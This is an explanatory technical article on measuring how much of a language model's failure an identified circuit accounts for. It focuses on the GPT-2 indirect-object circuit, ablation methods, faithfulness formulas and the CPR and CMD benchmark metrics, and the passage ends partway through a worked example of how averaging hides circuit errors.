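# Measuring how much of a model failure an identified circuit accounts for

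## Model failures, circuits and ablation: what is being measured

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does by working out its internal computations. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare this field to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers can study failures this way as well as successes, for example by looking for the parts of a language model that produced a false answer.

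A circuit rarely accounts for everything the model does on the prompts studied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, puts the usual share at 60–80% of "behavioural variance" but cites no measurement for it. Such a figure means little unless we know which behaviour the researchers measured, on which prompts, and what they did to the rest of the network during the measurement.

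### The running example

According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), the most studied language-model circuit performs a small task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence with two names, one of which occurs twice, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model fails if it gives "John", the repeated name.

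The model is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and is now considered tiny. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of 26 attention heads for the task.

### From a failure to a target behaviour

To measure a model failure, an investigator first has to fix a target behaviour, meaning a set of prompts and a quantity measured on them. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) also require a labelling rule that gives the correct answer for every prompt, since errors can't be counted without one. For indirect object identification (IOI), they generate prompts from 15 sentence templates, label the name that occurs once as correct, and restrict the model's choice to the two names. An error is a prompt on which the model scores the repeated name higher.

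Even with a rule like this in place, "the failure" can mean a single incident, a rate of failure or a task score.

For a single incident, the target is the prompt that went wrong together with a measure such as the margin by which the model preferred "John" to "Mary" on it. Barez and colleagues call a circuit found for one prompt "query-level", and note that the relevant computation may vary a good deal from one prompt to the next. Real incidents tend to run over many words or actions, while most current methods trace the computation behind a single token (a word or a piece of one). An investigator of a long output therefore has to pick the token at which it went wrong, and that token is part of the target.

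A model's failure rate is the share of prompts on which it errs, and it depends on the prompts and the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, on 0.7% of standard IOI prompts. The share rose to 23.4% when they made both names occur twice by inserting a sentence that mentioned the other name again, such as "Mary had a good day" just before John hands something over. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task, which implies a failure rate of about 20%. The scoring rule may explain part of the gap between this figure and 0.7%. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name was more probable than the other name, but the right name's average probability was only 49%, so another word may sometimes have been the most probable. Different prompts could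 also be responsible.

A task score averages some quantity over all the prompts, both those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. For IOI the quantity is usually the logit difference, the model's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one, and Wang and colleagues report an average of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. Successes dominate an average like this. Suppose a model gets 7 prompts in 1,000 wrong, each with a logit difference of −0.5, and a circuit matches the model on every other prompt but gets those seven right, each with a logit difference of 0.5. The circuit's average is only 0.007 higher than the model's, so the circuit looks almost perfect on the task score even though it reproduces none of the failures.

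### Components, connections and circuits

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It splits text into tokens and represents each token by a list of numbers. Twelve layers then update these lists in turn, with two kinds of component in each layer adding to them. The running total is called the residual stream.

The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each layer. They move information between positions in the text, so one head can carry a name from the start of a sentence to its end. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately and consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number. A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given prompt.

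Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers work with learned features instead. These are patterns of activation that a second network is trained to find, and each ideally matches one concept.

Every component adds to the same running total, and later components read from it, so each component is connected to all the later ones. The model can therefore be described as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges. A circuit is a part of this graph, and its complement is everything else in the model.

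Wang and colleagues chose attention heads at particular token positions as their nodes, and their circuit takes up 1.1% of all such pairs of head and position. They sort the 26 heads into seven groups, of which three do the main work:

- Duplicate Token Heads detect that a name has occurred before and pass on where it stood.
- S-Inhibition Heads use this signal to turn later heads away from the repeated name (the S stands for the subject, "John").
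- Name Mover Heads attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

The tests of the circuit left all the MLP layers running. In a separate check, removing every MLP layer after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit's measured performance therefore includes whatever those later layers contribute.

### Quantities measured on the output

At the last position, the model produces one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore determines the odds between them. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". A negative difference means that the model has made the IOI error.

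Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. Components add to the logits more or less directly, so a head that contributes one point in favour of "Mary" does so whatever the other heads are doing. Two extra points on a logit, however, can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Accuracy is coarser still, since it changes only when the top answer flips.

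The logit difference can be especially misleading for failures because it improves equally whether the right answer's logit rises or the wrong answer's falls. If a model strongly prefers the wrong answer "John", any crude damage that flattens its output brings the difference closer to zero, which can look like a partial repair. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

Two other measures use more of the model's output. Prediction loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near 0. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole probability distributions. If P is the full model's distribution and Q is the altered model's, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens *t* of P(*t*) × ln(P(*t*)/Q(*t*)). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

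Altering a model can raise its loss and produce a nonzero KL divergence from the original without changing the logit difference. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 50%, "John" 10% and all other tokens 40%, and an altered version gives them 25%, 5% and 70%, with the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. The alteration halves the probability of both names, so "Mary" is still five times as probable as "John" and the logit difference stays at 1.61. But the loss on "Mary" rises from 0.69 to 1.39, and the KL divergence between the two versions is 0.19.

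Loss also depends on what the circuit's outputs are compared with. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare them with the full model's predictions, while others use the correct labels. A circuit that corrects the model's mistakes scores better than the model when measured against the labels, but those corrections count as discrepancies when measured against the model's predictions.

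### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method for non-specialists, uses two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
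3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, and at one layer and one position overwrite the activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. If the answer doesn't change, that information is elsewhere. Researchers repeat the third run over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

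A patching result reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model stores the language of the text, and could entirely miss where it recalls the city.

The result of patching can also depend on its direction. The clean prompt shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit that these tests can disagree. If component C needs input from both A and B, restoring A alone in the corrupted run achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks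 the behaviour. If either input is enough for C, restoring A alone succeeds, and corrupting A alone has no visible effect because B still supplies its input. Patching one component at a time in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the mechanism.

### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the prompt. Four kinds are in common use.

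| Kind | What replaces the activation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average |
| Mean | The component's average activation over a set of prompts | It removes only what varies within that set |
| Resample | The component's activation on another prompt | It can bring in false information from that prompt |
| Optimal | A constant tuned to keep the output close to the full model's | It has to be fitted afresh for each component and set of prompts |

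Li and Janson separate two effects that replacing an activation can have. The replacement deletes the information about the prompt that the activation passed to the rest of the network, which is the intended effect. It may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, an activation taken from a sentence about Gary can make later layers process the current sentence as if it were about Gary, or give them conflicting signals of a kind that never arose in training.

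Optimal ablation makes the second effect as small as a fixed replacement can. Li and Janson start with the mean as the constant and adjust it by gradient descent until the loss against the full model's predictions stops falling. In principle, no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do better, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of individual constants, and none of those is lower than the loss of the best constant. Optimal ablation is therefore the most lenient of the four methods by construction.

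In mean ablation, the prompts used to compute the average determine what information is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved the fact of repetition, which the task depends on. They computed a separate average for each template to keep the grammar while removing the names and the repetition.

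Resample ablation also requires a choice, because the replacement activations can come from a random prompt or from a matched one that uses the same template with different names. Li and Janson note that a matched prompt still carries some information about the original, so the ablation removes only part of that information. The choice among all these options can change a circuit's score considerably.

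### Running a circuit alone

To run a circuit alone, researchers run the whole model and ablate everything outside the circuit. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues first compute each head's average activation on the three-name sentences. They then give the model an ordinary IOI prompt and, as it runs, replace the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average at each token position. The circuit's heads compute as usual on the resulting inputs. Wang and colleagues then take the difference between the logits of the two names and average it over many prompts.

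Miller and colleagues compare this with another test of a circuit, which starts from the corrupted prompt and patches clean activations into the circuit. That test lets the clean signal pass through connections outside the circuit, whereas ablating the complement confines it to the circuit. They also distinguish between ablating nodes and edges. Ablating a node, such as a head, changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what a single later component receives.

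An investigator who has a target behaviour, a circuit and a way to run the circuit alone can ask how much of the failure the circuit accounts for. The rest is the residual. In the running example, Wang and colleagues searched for the heads that lead GPT-2 small to the right name. Someone who wants to know why the model occasionally answers "John" instead can start from the same 26 heads, but has to establish separately whether they also produce that answer.

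## Faithfulness: how much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces on its own

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the full model when the rest of the model is ablated. Several formulas go by this name, and they can give different numbers for the same circuit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, notes that researchers often define the measure ad hoc.

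### The formulas

Suppose a model's average logit difference on a set of prompts is 4.0. The average is 3.3 when researchers run the circuit alone, and 0.5 when they ablate every component (the empty-circuit baseline).

The simplest measure is the absolute gap, |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. Here F(M) is 4.0 and F(C) is 3.3, so the gap is 0.7. A perfect circuit would have a gap of 0. Whether 0.7 is large depends on the model's own logit difference, so researchers usually turn the gap into a share. Dividing F(C) by F(M) gives 0.825.

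This share credits the circuit with the 0.5 that remains even when no component carries any information about the prompt. The normalized ratio subtracts that baseline from both values:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)) = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.80

F(∅) stands for the empty circuit. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and a score of 1 means the circuit's average logit difference equals the full model's.

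The ratio also works for failures. Suppose the model wrongly answers "John" on one prompt, with a logit difference of −1.0. The logit difference is 0.5 for the empty circuit and −0.7 for the circuit. The score is (−0.7 − 0.5) / (−1.0 − 0.5), which is again 0.80, so the circuit reproduces 80% of the shift towards the wrong answer.

Faithfulness can also be based on KL divergence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the divergence between the full model's distribution and the circuit's at the last position. This divergence has no upper limit. *MechRL* (2026) converts the divergence into a score, 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is a reference divergence. A circuit with a divergence of 0.3 and a reference of 1.5 would score 0.80. Unlike the 0.80 above, this score describes the whole distribution, including tokens unrelated to the two names.

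Top-answer accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit's highest-scoring answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues count how often the circuit's top answer matches the model's. Both versions ignore the size of the margin. If the circuit's logit difference is 3.3 on every prompt and the model's is 4.0, their top answers match every time, but the circuit's normalized ratio is 0.80.

### What a score of 0.80 means

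A normalized ratio of 0.80 means that, for one set of prompts and one kind of ablation, the circuit alone produces 80% of the rise in average logit difference from the empty circuit to the full model. It doesn't mean that the circuit gives the model's answer on 80% of the prompts or caused 80% of the failures.

A faithfulness of 0.80 means the circuit fails to reproduce 20% of the behaviour, but the ratio can't show where in the network that 20% comes from. The complement would not necessarily score 0.20 when run alone. If the behaviour needs one component from the circuit and one from the complement, both could score 0, and if either component is enough, both could score 1.

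A high score also doesn't show that the circuit is specific to the task. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias and factual knowledge about gender in language models, looked for separate circuits for several ways of predicting gender. The circuit for predictions from stereotypes was more faithful on a pronoun task than the circuit found for that task. Faithfulness measures average behaviour on a task, so any set of components that produces the right average will score well.

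### The 87% of the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed this measure in 2022, along with completeness and minimality, to test their indirect object circuit. They measured faithfulness as the absolute gap between the average logit differences of the circuit and the full model. The circuit's average was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, a gap of 13%, so they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

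The 87% figure does not subtract an empty-circuit baseline, so it would equal the normalized ratio only if the empty circuit's logit difference were 0. With a baseline of 0.5, as in the worked example, the same circuit would score 85%.

Wang and colleagues did not treat the 87% as sufficient evidence for their circuit. They also tested a "naïve" circuit with only 13 of the 26 heads. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. On their definition a lower score means a smaller gap, although they describe the two circuits as comparable. Their case for the larger circuit therefore depends on the other two tests.

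In 2026, Zhang and colleagues retested the 26-head circuit on newly generated prompts, using the normalized ratio. The circuit scored 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.906 under optimal ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation with three-name sentences. The scores differ because the researchers ablated the parts of the model outside the circuit in different ways. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) write in their paper on *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis, that the choice of ablation can even reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

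The 0.956 is the closest counterpart to the 87%, since Wang and colleagues also used mean ablation. Subtracting a baseline is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A gap of 0.46 gives a normalized score of 0.956 only if the empty circuit favours the wrong name by almost 7 logits, and a model with no information about the names should favour neither by much. The prompts or the details of the ablation probably differ as well. The 87% is therefore best read as the result of one measurement in 2022 rather than a fixed property of the circuit.

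### Scores above 1 and below 0

The normalized ratio has no upper limit, because some components work against the behaviour. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that Wang and colleagues call Negative Name Movers. Like the Name Mover Heads, they attend to names, but they lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model hedge, reducing its loss when it is wrong.

A circuit that leaves out the opposing components can have a larger logit difference than the full model. Suppose that in the worked example the helpful components add 5.5 to the baseline of 0.5 and the opposing ones subtract 2.0, giving the full model's 4.0. A circuit with all the helpful components and none of the opposing ones would have a logit difference of 6.0 and a score of 1.57. A score above 1 is therefore as much a mismatch as a score below 1. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, two automatically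 found circuits for the indirect object task scored above 1 under mean ablation. The circuit from ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections one by one if the output hardly changes without them, scored 1.167. The circuit from Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep, scored 1.486.

A circuit can also score exactly 1 while missing components. If it omits some that raise the metric by a total of 1.0 and others that lower it by 1.0, the omissions cancel and the circuit's average matches the model's.

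Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report some of the most extreme scores. They studied garden-path sentences, which first suggest one structure but turn out to have another. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was" if the bill is the subject of a new clause. The target behaviour was the logit difference between the two continuations. The circuits consisted of learned features whose estimated effect on the model's preference exceeded a threshold.

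| Model | Sentence type | Features in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "After the politician signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "After the politician signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

Hanna and Mueller think the 3.48 probably means that the circuit lacked many features that promote the garden-path reading, so nothing counteracted the features that remained. They attribute the 0.07 to size, since Gemma-2-2b is much larger than Pythia-70m and a faithful circuit for it would need many more features. It scored this low even though they left all the features in the model's first three layers running. When they lowered the threshold to include more features, the scores approached 1 slowly and unevenly. Getting close took many hundreds of features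 in Pythia-70m and thousands in Gemma-2-2b, too many to label by hand.

Scores can also fall below 0. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits that an automatic method found for the indirect object task in GPT-2, each with 5% of the model's connections. On the sentence types they were found for, the circuit for passive sentences scored −0.52 and the circuit for sentences with three people scored −0.85. In the worked example, a score of −0.85 would correspond to a logit difference of about −2.5, so the circuit would give the wrong name the higher logit. A circuit that contains the opposing components but too few of the helpful ones could produce a negative score.

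A small denominator may also produce an extreme score. If the full model's logit difference is 0.7 and the empty circuit's is 0.5, a circuit with a logit difference of 1.2 scores 3.5, although it misses the model's value by only half a logit. This matters particularly for failures because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a model's errors may be concentrated on prompts where the margin between the answers is small. Reporting the three raw values next to the ratio lets a reader distinguish a large mismatch from a small denominator.

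### Why one score at one circuit size says little

A circuit that contains the whole model has a faithfulness of exactly 1, so judging a score requires knowing the circuit's size. Under resample ablation, the ACDC circuit in the tests by Zhang and colleagues has 402 connections and scores 0.887. Another circuit, found with EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of every connection from gradients, has 6,498 connections and scores 0.905. The second circuit is 16 times as large and scores 0.018 higher.

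Researchers often choose the smallest circuit that reaches some faithfulness threshold. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, sets the threshold at 85%, and *GKnow* sets it at 80%. These thresholds are conventions, and changing them can change the conclusion.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) finds that which of two models has the simpler circuit depends on how faithful the circuit must be. It compares the indirect object circuits of two versions of a model, one trained in the standard way and one trained adversarially, that is, on inputs altered to make it fail. At a faithfulness threshold of 85%, the two circuits are the same size. Above that threshold, the standard model's curve of faithfulness against circuit size flattens, so it needs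 a much larger circuit to recover the rest of the behaviour, while the adversarially trained model's curve keeps climbing steeply. But the area under the whole curve is larger for the standard model (0.87 against 0.60), because its smaller, less faithful circuits recover more of the behaviour than the other model's circuits of the same size.

### Two areas under one curve: CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark around such curves, since they wanted to compare methods without letting the choice of a single size decide the result. Each method ranks the model's connections or components by importance. The researchers then build ten circuits from the ranking, containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's connections, and compute the normalized ratio *f* for each. Two areas summarize the resulting curve:

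- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, ∫ *f*(C_k) d*k*, where *k* is the share of connections in the circuit. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, ∫ |1 − *f*(C_k)| d*k*. Zero is best.

The two can rank methods in opposite orders. The table below shows this for two invented methods, with the areas computed from 10% of connections upwards to simplify the arithmetic.

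| | *f* at 10% | *f* at 20% | *f* at 50% | *f* at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Method B | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.13 | 0.23 |

Method B adds the helpful components first and the opposing ones last, so its circuits overshoot the full model's performance until they include nearly every component. This gives it the better CPR but the worse CMD. Mueller and colleagues regard both metrics as serving legitimate goals. CPR suits finding the components that help the model do the task, while CMD suits finding every component with a strong effect, including those that make performance worse.

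CMD is more appropriate than CPR for a model failure, because CPR rewards a circuit for doing the task better than the model. If such a circuit gives the right answer where the model gave the wrong one, it has left out something needed to explain the failure. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark, also suggests CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including an undesirable one.

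*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods that correctly identify strong opposing components, because adding these components to the circuit early lowers *f* and raises CMD. Whether CMD rises depends on what else the circuit contains. In the worked example, adding an opposing component worth −0.7 to the circuit that scores 0.80 would lower its score to 0.60, further from the model's. Adding all the opposing components to the circuit that scores 1.57 would bring it to exactly 1. The objection is therefore sound for circuits that are still too small to reproduce the behaviour, and a poor CMD may reflect the order in which a method adds components more than which ones it finds.

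Both areas also give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with more than 50% of the connections take up half of the horizontal axis, and those with less than 1% take up only a hundredth of it. If a method's 1% circuit scored 0 instead of 1 and nothing else changed, its CMD would rise by only 0.0075. Researchers who want a circuit small enough to describe care most about the part of the curve for small circuits, so they have to look at the curve itself.

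On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the best methods in the benchmark reach a CMD of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.75 when connections are ranked at random. The distance is larger on harder tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder of two sets of school science questions, the best method reaches 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random rankings.

A low CMD does not guarantee that a method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect object task, then measured how often each method ranks a connection from that circuit above one from outside it. A perfect score is 1, and guessing should give about 0.5. The method that patches every connection in turn had the lowest CMD on GPT-2 small but scored only 0.28 on the model with the known circuit. The two results come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that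 running the method on fewer examples may have lowered its score.

### Circuits made of single neurons

The size of a circuit also depends on the unit researchers count. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits of single neurons can be as small as circuits of learned features. They tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The target behaviour was the logit difference between the two verb forms. For each of four sentence types, the researchers ranked the model's units on 300 pairs of sentences, then computed the normalized ratio on 40 other pairs while mean-ablating every unit outside the circuit.

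With about 200 MLP neurons, the circuits reached what Arora and colleagues call near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating those neurons removed almost all of the behaviour. They got circuits this small partly by using the neurons' activations inside the MLP layer instead of the layer's output, which alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also ranked the neurons with RelP, a method that replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear ones when it traces influence backwards from the output. They still tested the circuits on the original model, without these replacements.

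These 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The test ablates only the other MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep computing and contribute to the score. The count of 200 also excludes the connections between the neurons. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections as well, starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. The same behaviour in the same model therefore has a circuit of 200 parts at near-perfect faithfulness or about 100,000 parts at just over 80%, depending on whether the parts are neurons or connections.

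RelP also does well on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, where its average CMD for Llama 3.1 is 0.08, equal to that of the best earlier method. But the benchmark's units are whole attention heads and MLP layers, so this result supports the ranking method and is not evidence about circuits of neurons.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model works out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. They found 257 neurons with a strong influence on the answer, hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They tested the groups by steering, which means multiplying the neurons' activations by a constant and recording how the answer changes. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering can show that the 23 neurons influence the answer, but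 it doesn't measure how much of the preference for "Austin" they would produce with everything else ablated. The near-perfect score was measured for the agreement circuits and doesn't apply to this one.

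## Why the same circuit can get very different faithfulness scores

The 26-head IOI circuit scored 87% in 2022, but in the 2026 tests its score ranged from 64.4% under resample ablation to 95.6% under mean ablation.

Miller and colleagues made the most detailed study of these differences in 2024. They list six choices that any ablation test involves: the size of the units (heads, neurons or features); whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; the replacement value; the token positions; whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or the rest of the model. No two of the seven published analyses they compared made all six choices the same way.

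### Retesting the 87%

Wang and colleagues got their 87% faithfulness score by mean-ablating heads, which means replacing each ablated head's output with its average, here taken over about seven three-name sentences from the same template. They let the circuit's heads run only at the token positions where the circuit needs them. Miller and colleagues varied these choices and measured the effect on the score.

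| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Mean | Resample | Lower |
| What to ablate | Heads | Connections | Substantially higher |
| Token positions | Those the circuit specifies | Every position | Lower |
| Sentences behind each mean | About seven per template | More | Higher |
| Averaging | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios | Substantially higher |

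The score also depends on the prompts. The circuit scores higher on sentences where the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than on those where the other name comes first. Wang and colleagues used a mix of both.

The result for connections casts the most doubt on the original claim. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so the most direct test is to ablate all other connections at those positions. The median score in that test was well over 100%, which means the circuit alone usually favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model does. Ablating heads instead keeps all the connections between the remaining heads, including some that the circuit leaves out. Those extra connections may work against the right name on balance, which would explain why removing them raises the score.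 The 87% is therefore the score of a circuit with more connections than the one Wang and colleagues described.

The number of sentences used to compute each mean may explain part of the later 95.6%. An average over seven sentences probably keeps traces of the particular names in them, which could push the model towards wrong answers. The score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more sentences.

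They found similar problems with two other published circuits. One predicts the next parameter name in a Python docstring, in a small attention-only model. It scored much better when they replaced connections with means than when they resampled them. Unlike in the IOI test, the score was lower when they kept the circuit only at its specified token positions, so heads in the circuit seem to do important work at positions the circuit omits.

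The other circuit identifies whether a famous athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. With the whole model ablated, accuracy is about 33% under mean ablation, the rate for guessing, but 0% under resampling, because the replacement activations always come from an athlete in a different sport and push the model towards that sport. The circuit alone also got 0% under resampling, but that isn't good evidence that it does nothing, since the other athlete's signal was competing with it. Miller and colleagues add that the researchers who found the circuit were looking for the place where the model recalls the sport and did not claim to have the full circuit.

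Later tests confirm that resampling lowers the IOI circuit's score, but a circuit with a low score on the logit difference can still give the same answers as the full model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, resampled every connection outside a 963-connection version of the IOI circuit and counted how often its answer matched the full model's. It matched 99% of the time, while the docstring circuit matched 34% of the time. The docstring circuit therefore does poorly under resampling on both measures, whereas for the IOI circuit resampling seems to change the logit difference much more than the answer.

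### The replacement value is part of the question

Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer with a known mechanism to show that researchers can't determine which ablation gives a circuit's true faithfulness score until they say what the circuit is supposed to do.

One study used Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit is known. The program reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One attention head uses each character's position, which it receives through a connection from the input. Because positions are the same in every prompt, the head still receives the correct ones when researchers resample this connection from another prompt, and the connection looks unnecessary. It looks essential if they replace it with zeros, which removes the position information.

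An earlier study tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model. The methods relied on resampling, but the answer key listed the connections needed under zero ablation, and none of the three seemed to recover the circuit fully. Miller and colleagues used an answer key based on resampling and adapted two of the methods to work on connections instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

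By the same reasoning, zero ablation on the IOI task requires the circuit to include the components that signal a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that signal, so it tests only the choice between names. For a failure, the right replacement depends on what went wrong. If the model wrote "John" instead of "Mary", a mean over sentences that all end with a name is suitable. If it named a person when it should have declined to, that mean would supply the signal to produce a name, which is what the investigator wants to explain.

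### A circuit that keeps nothing under one replacement

The replacement value can also make a test useless. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. Each prompt pairs sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for complaints, and ends with an unlabelled sentence. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

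Researchers identified 67 of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-4B as carrying out the task. They kept these heads and the late MLP layers, and replaced the outputs of the remaining heads at the final position, where the model gives its answer. All earlier positions ran normally. The test therefore measures how the model reads the answer from the examples, but not how it stored the examples.

Gao and Gao first kept 67 heads and replaced every other head's output with its average on ordinary text. The margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79 for rare-word labels such as "zorp", and from 0.55 to −0.88 for labels such as "foo", so the 67 heads preserved none of the behaviour. But keeping a random set of 67 heads, or no heads at all, gave about equally bad results. The ordinary-text averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' actual outputs as averages over the task's own prompts. Gao and Gao conclude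 that replacing about a thousand heads with such values gives the late layers an input unlike any they normally receive, so the test can't distinguish one set of heads from another.

They then used replacements from matched prompts, which have the same format and pair of labels. The margins below are the full model's margin plus the differences they report.

| Replacement | Heads kept | Margin, labels like "zorp" | Margin, labels like "foo" |
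|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | All | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| Mean over ordinary text | 67 | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| Mean over matched prompts | 79 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Another matched prompt | 79 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Mean over matched prompts | 189 | 2.76 | 1.48 |
| Another matched prompt | 189 | 2.40 | 1.44 |

Gao and Gao added heads after testing them one at a time, so the matched results are for larger circuits. The rows with 67 and 79 heads therefore differ in both circuit size and replacement method. The case where they kept no heads gives a cleaner comparison. For labels like "zorp", the margin was −0.82 with ordinary-text averages and 0.19 with resampling from a matched prompt, and that difference of about 1 comes entirely from the replacement method.

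With 79 heads, the circuit keeps between half and three quarters of the full model's margin, depending on the labels and the replacement. With 189 heads, its margin is 2.1 to 2.7 times the full model's. Gao and Gao consider the 189-head circuit complete within the layers that matter for the task, because the heads it omits from those layers have a net negative effect on the margin. But the circuit matches the full model poorly, and an investigator trying to explain a wrong answer would need the omitted heads that reduce the margin.

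Gao and Gao also made an easy mistake in their first version of the matched test. They took the replacement from the next prompt in the dataset, which had the same list of sentences under a different pair of labels. On prompts with arbitrary labels, the next prompt had the same underlying rule, so the replacement supplied evidence for the right answer and the 79 heads appeared to beat the full model by 0.49. Once they matched the label pair, the same heads fell 0.28 short of the full model. On prompts whose labels were meaningful words, the next prompt had its labels swapped, so the replacement supplied evidence for the wrong answer.

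### How an average hides a failure

A circuit's errors on different prompts can go in opposite directions and cancel when averaged, so the circuit can match the model's average logit difference exactly and still not account for the failure.

| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |

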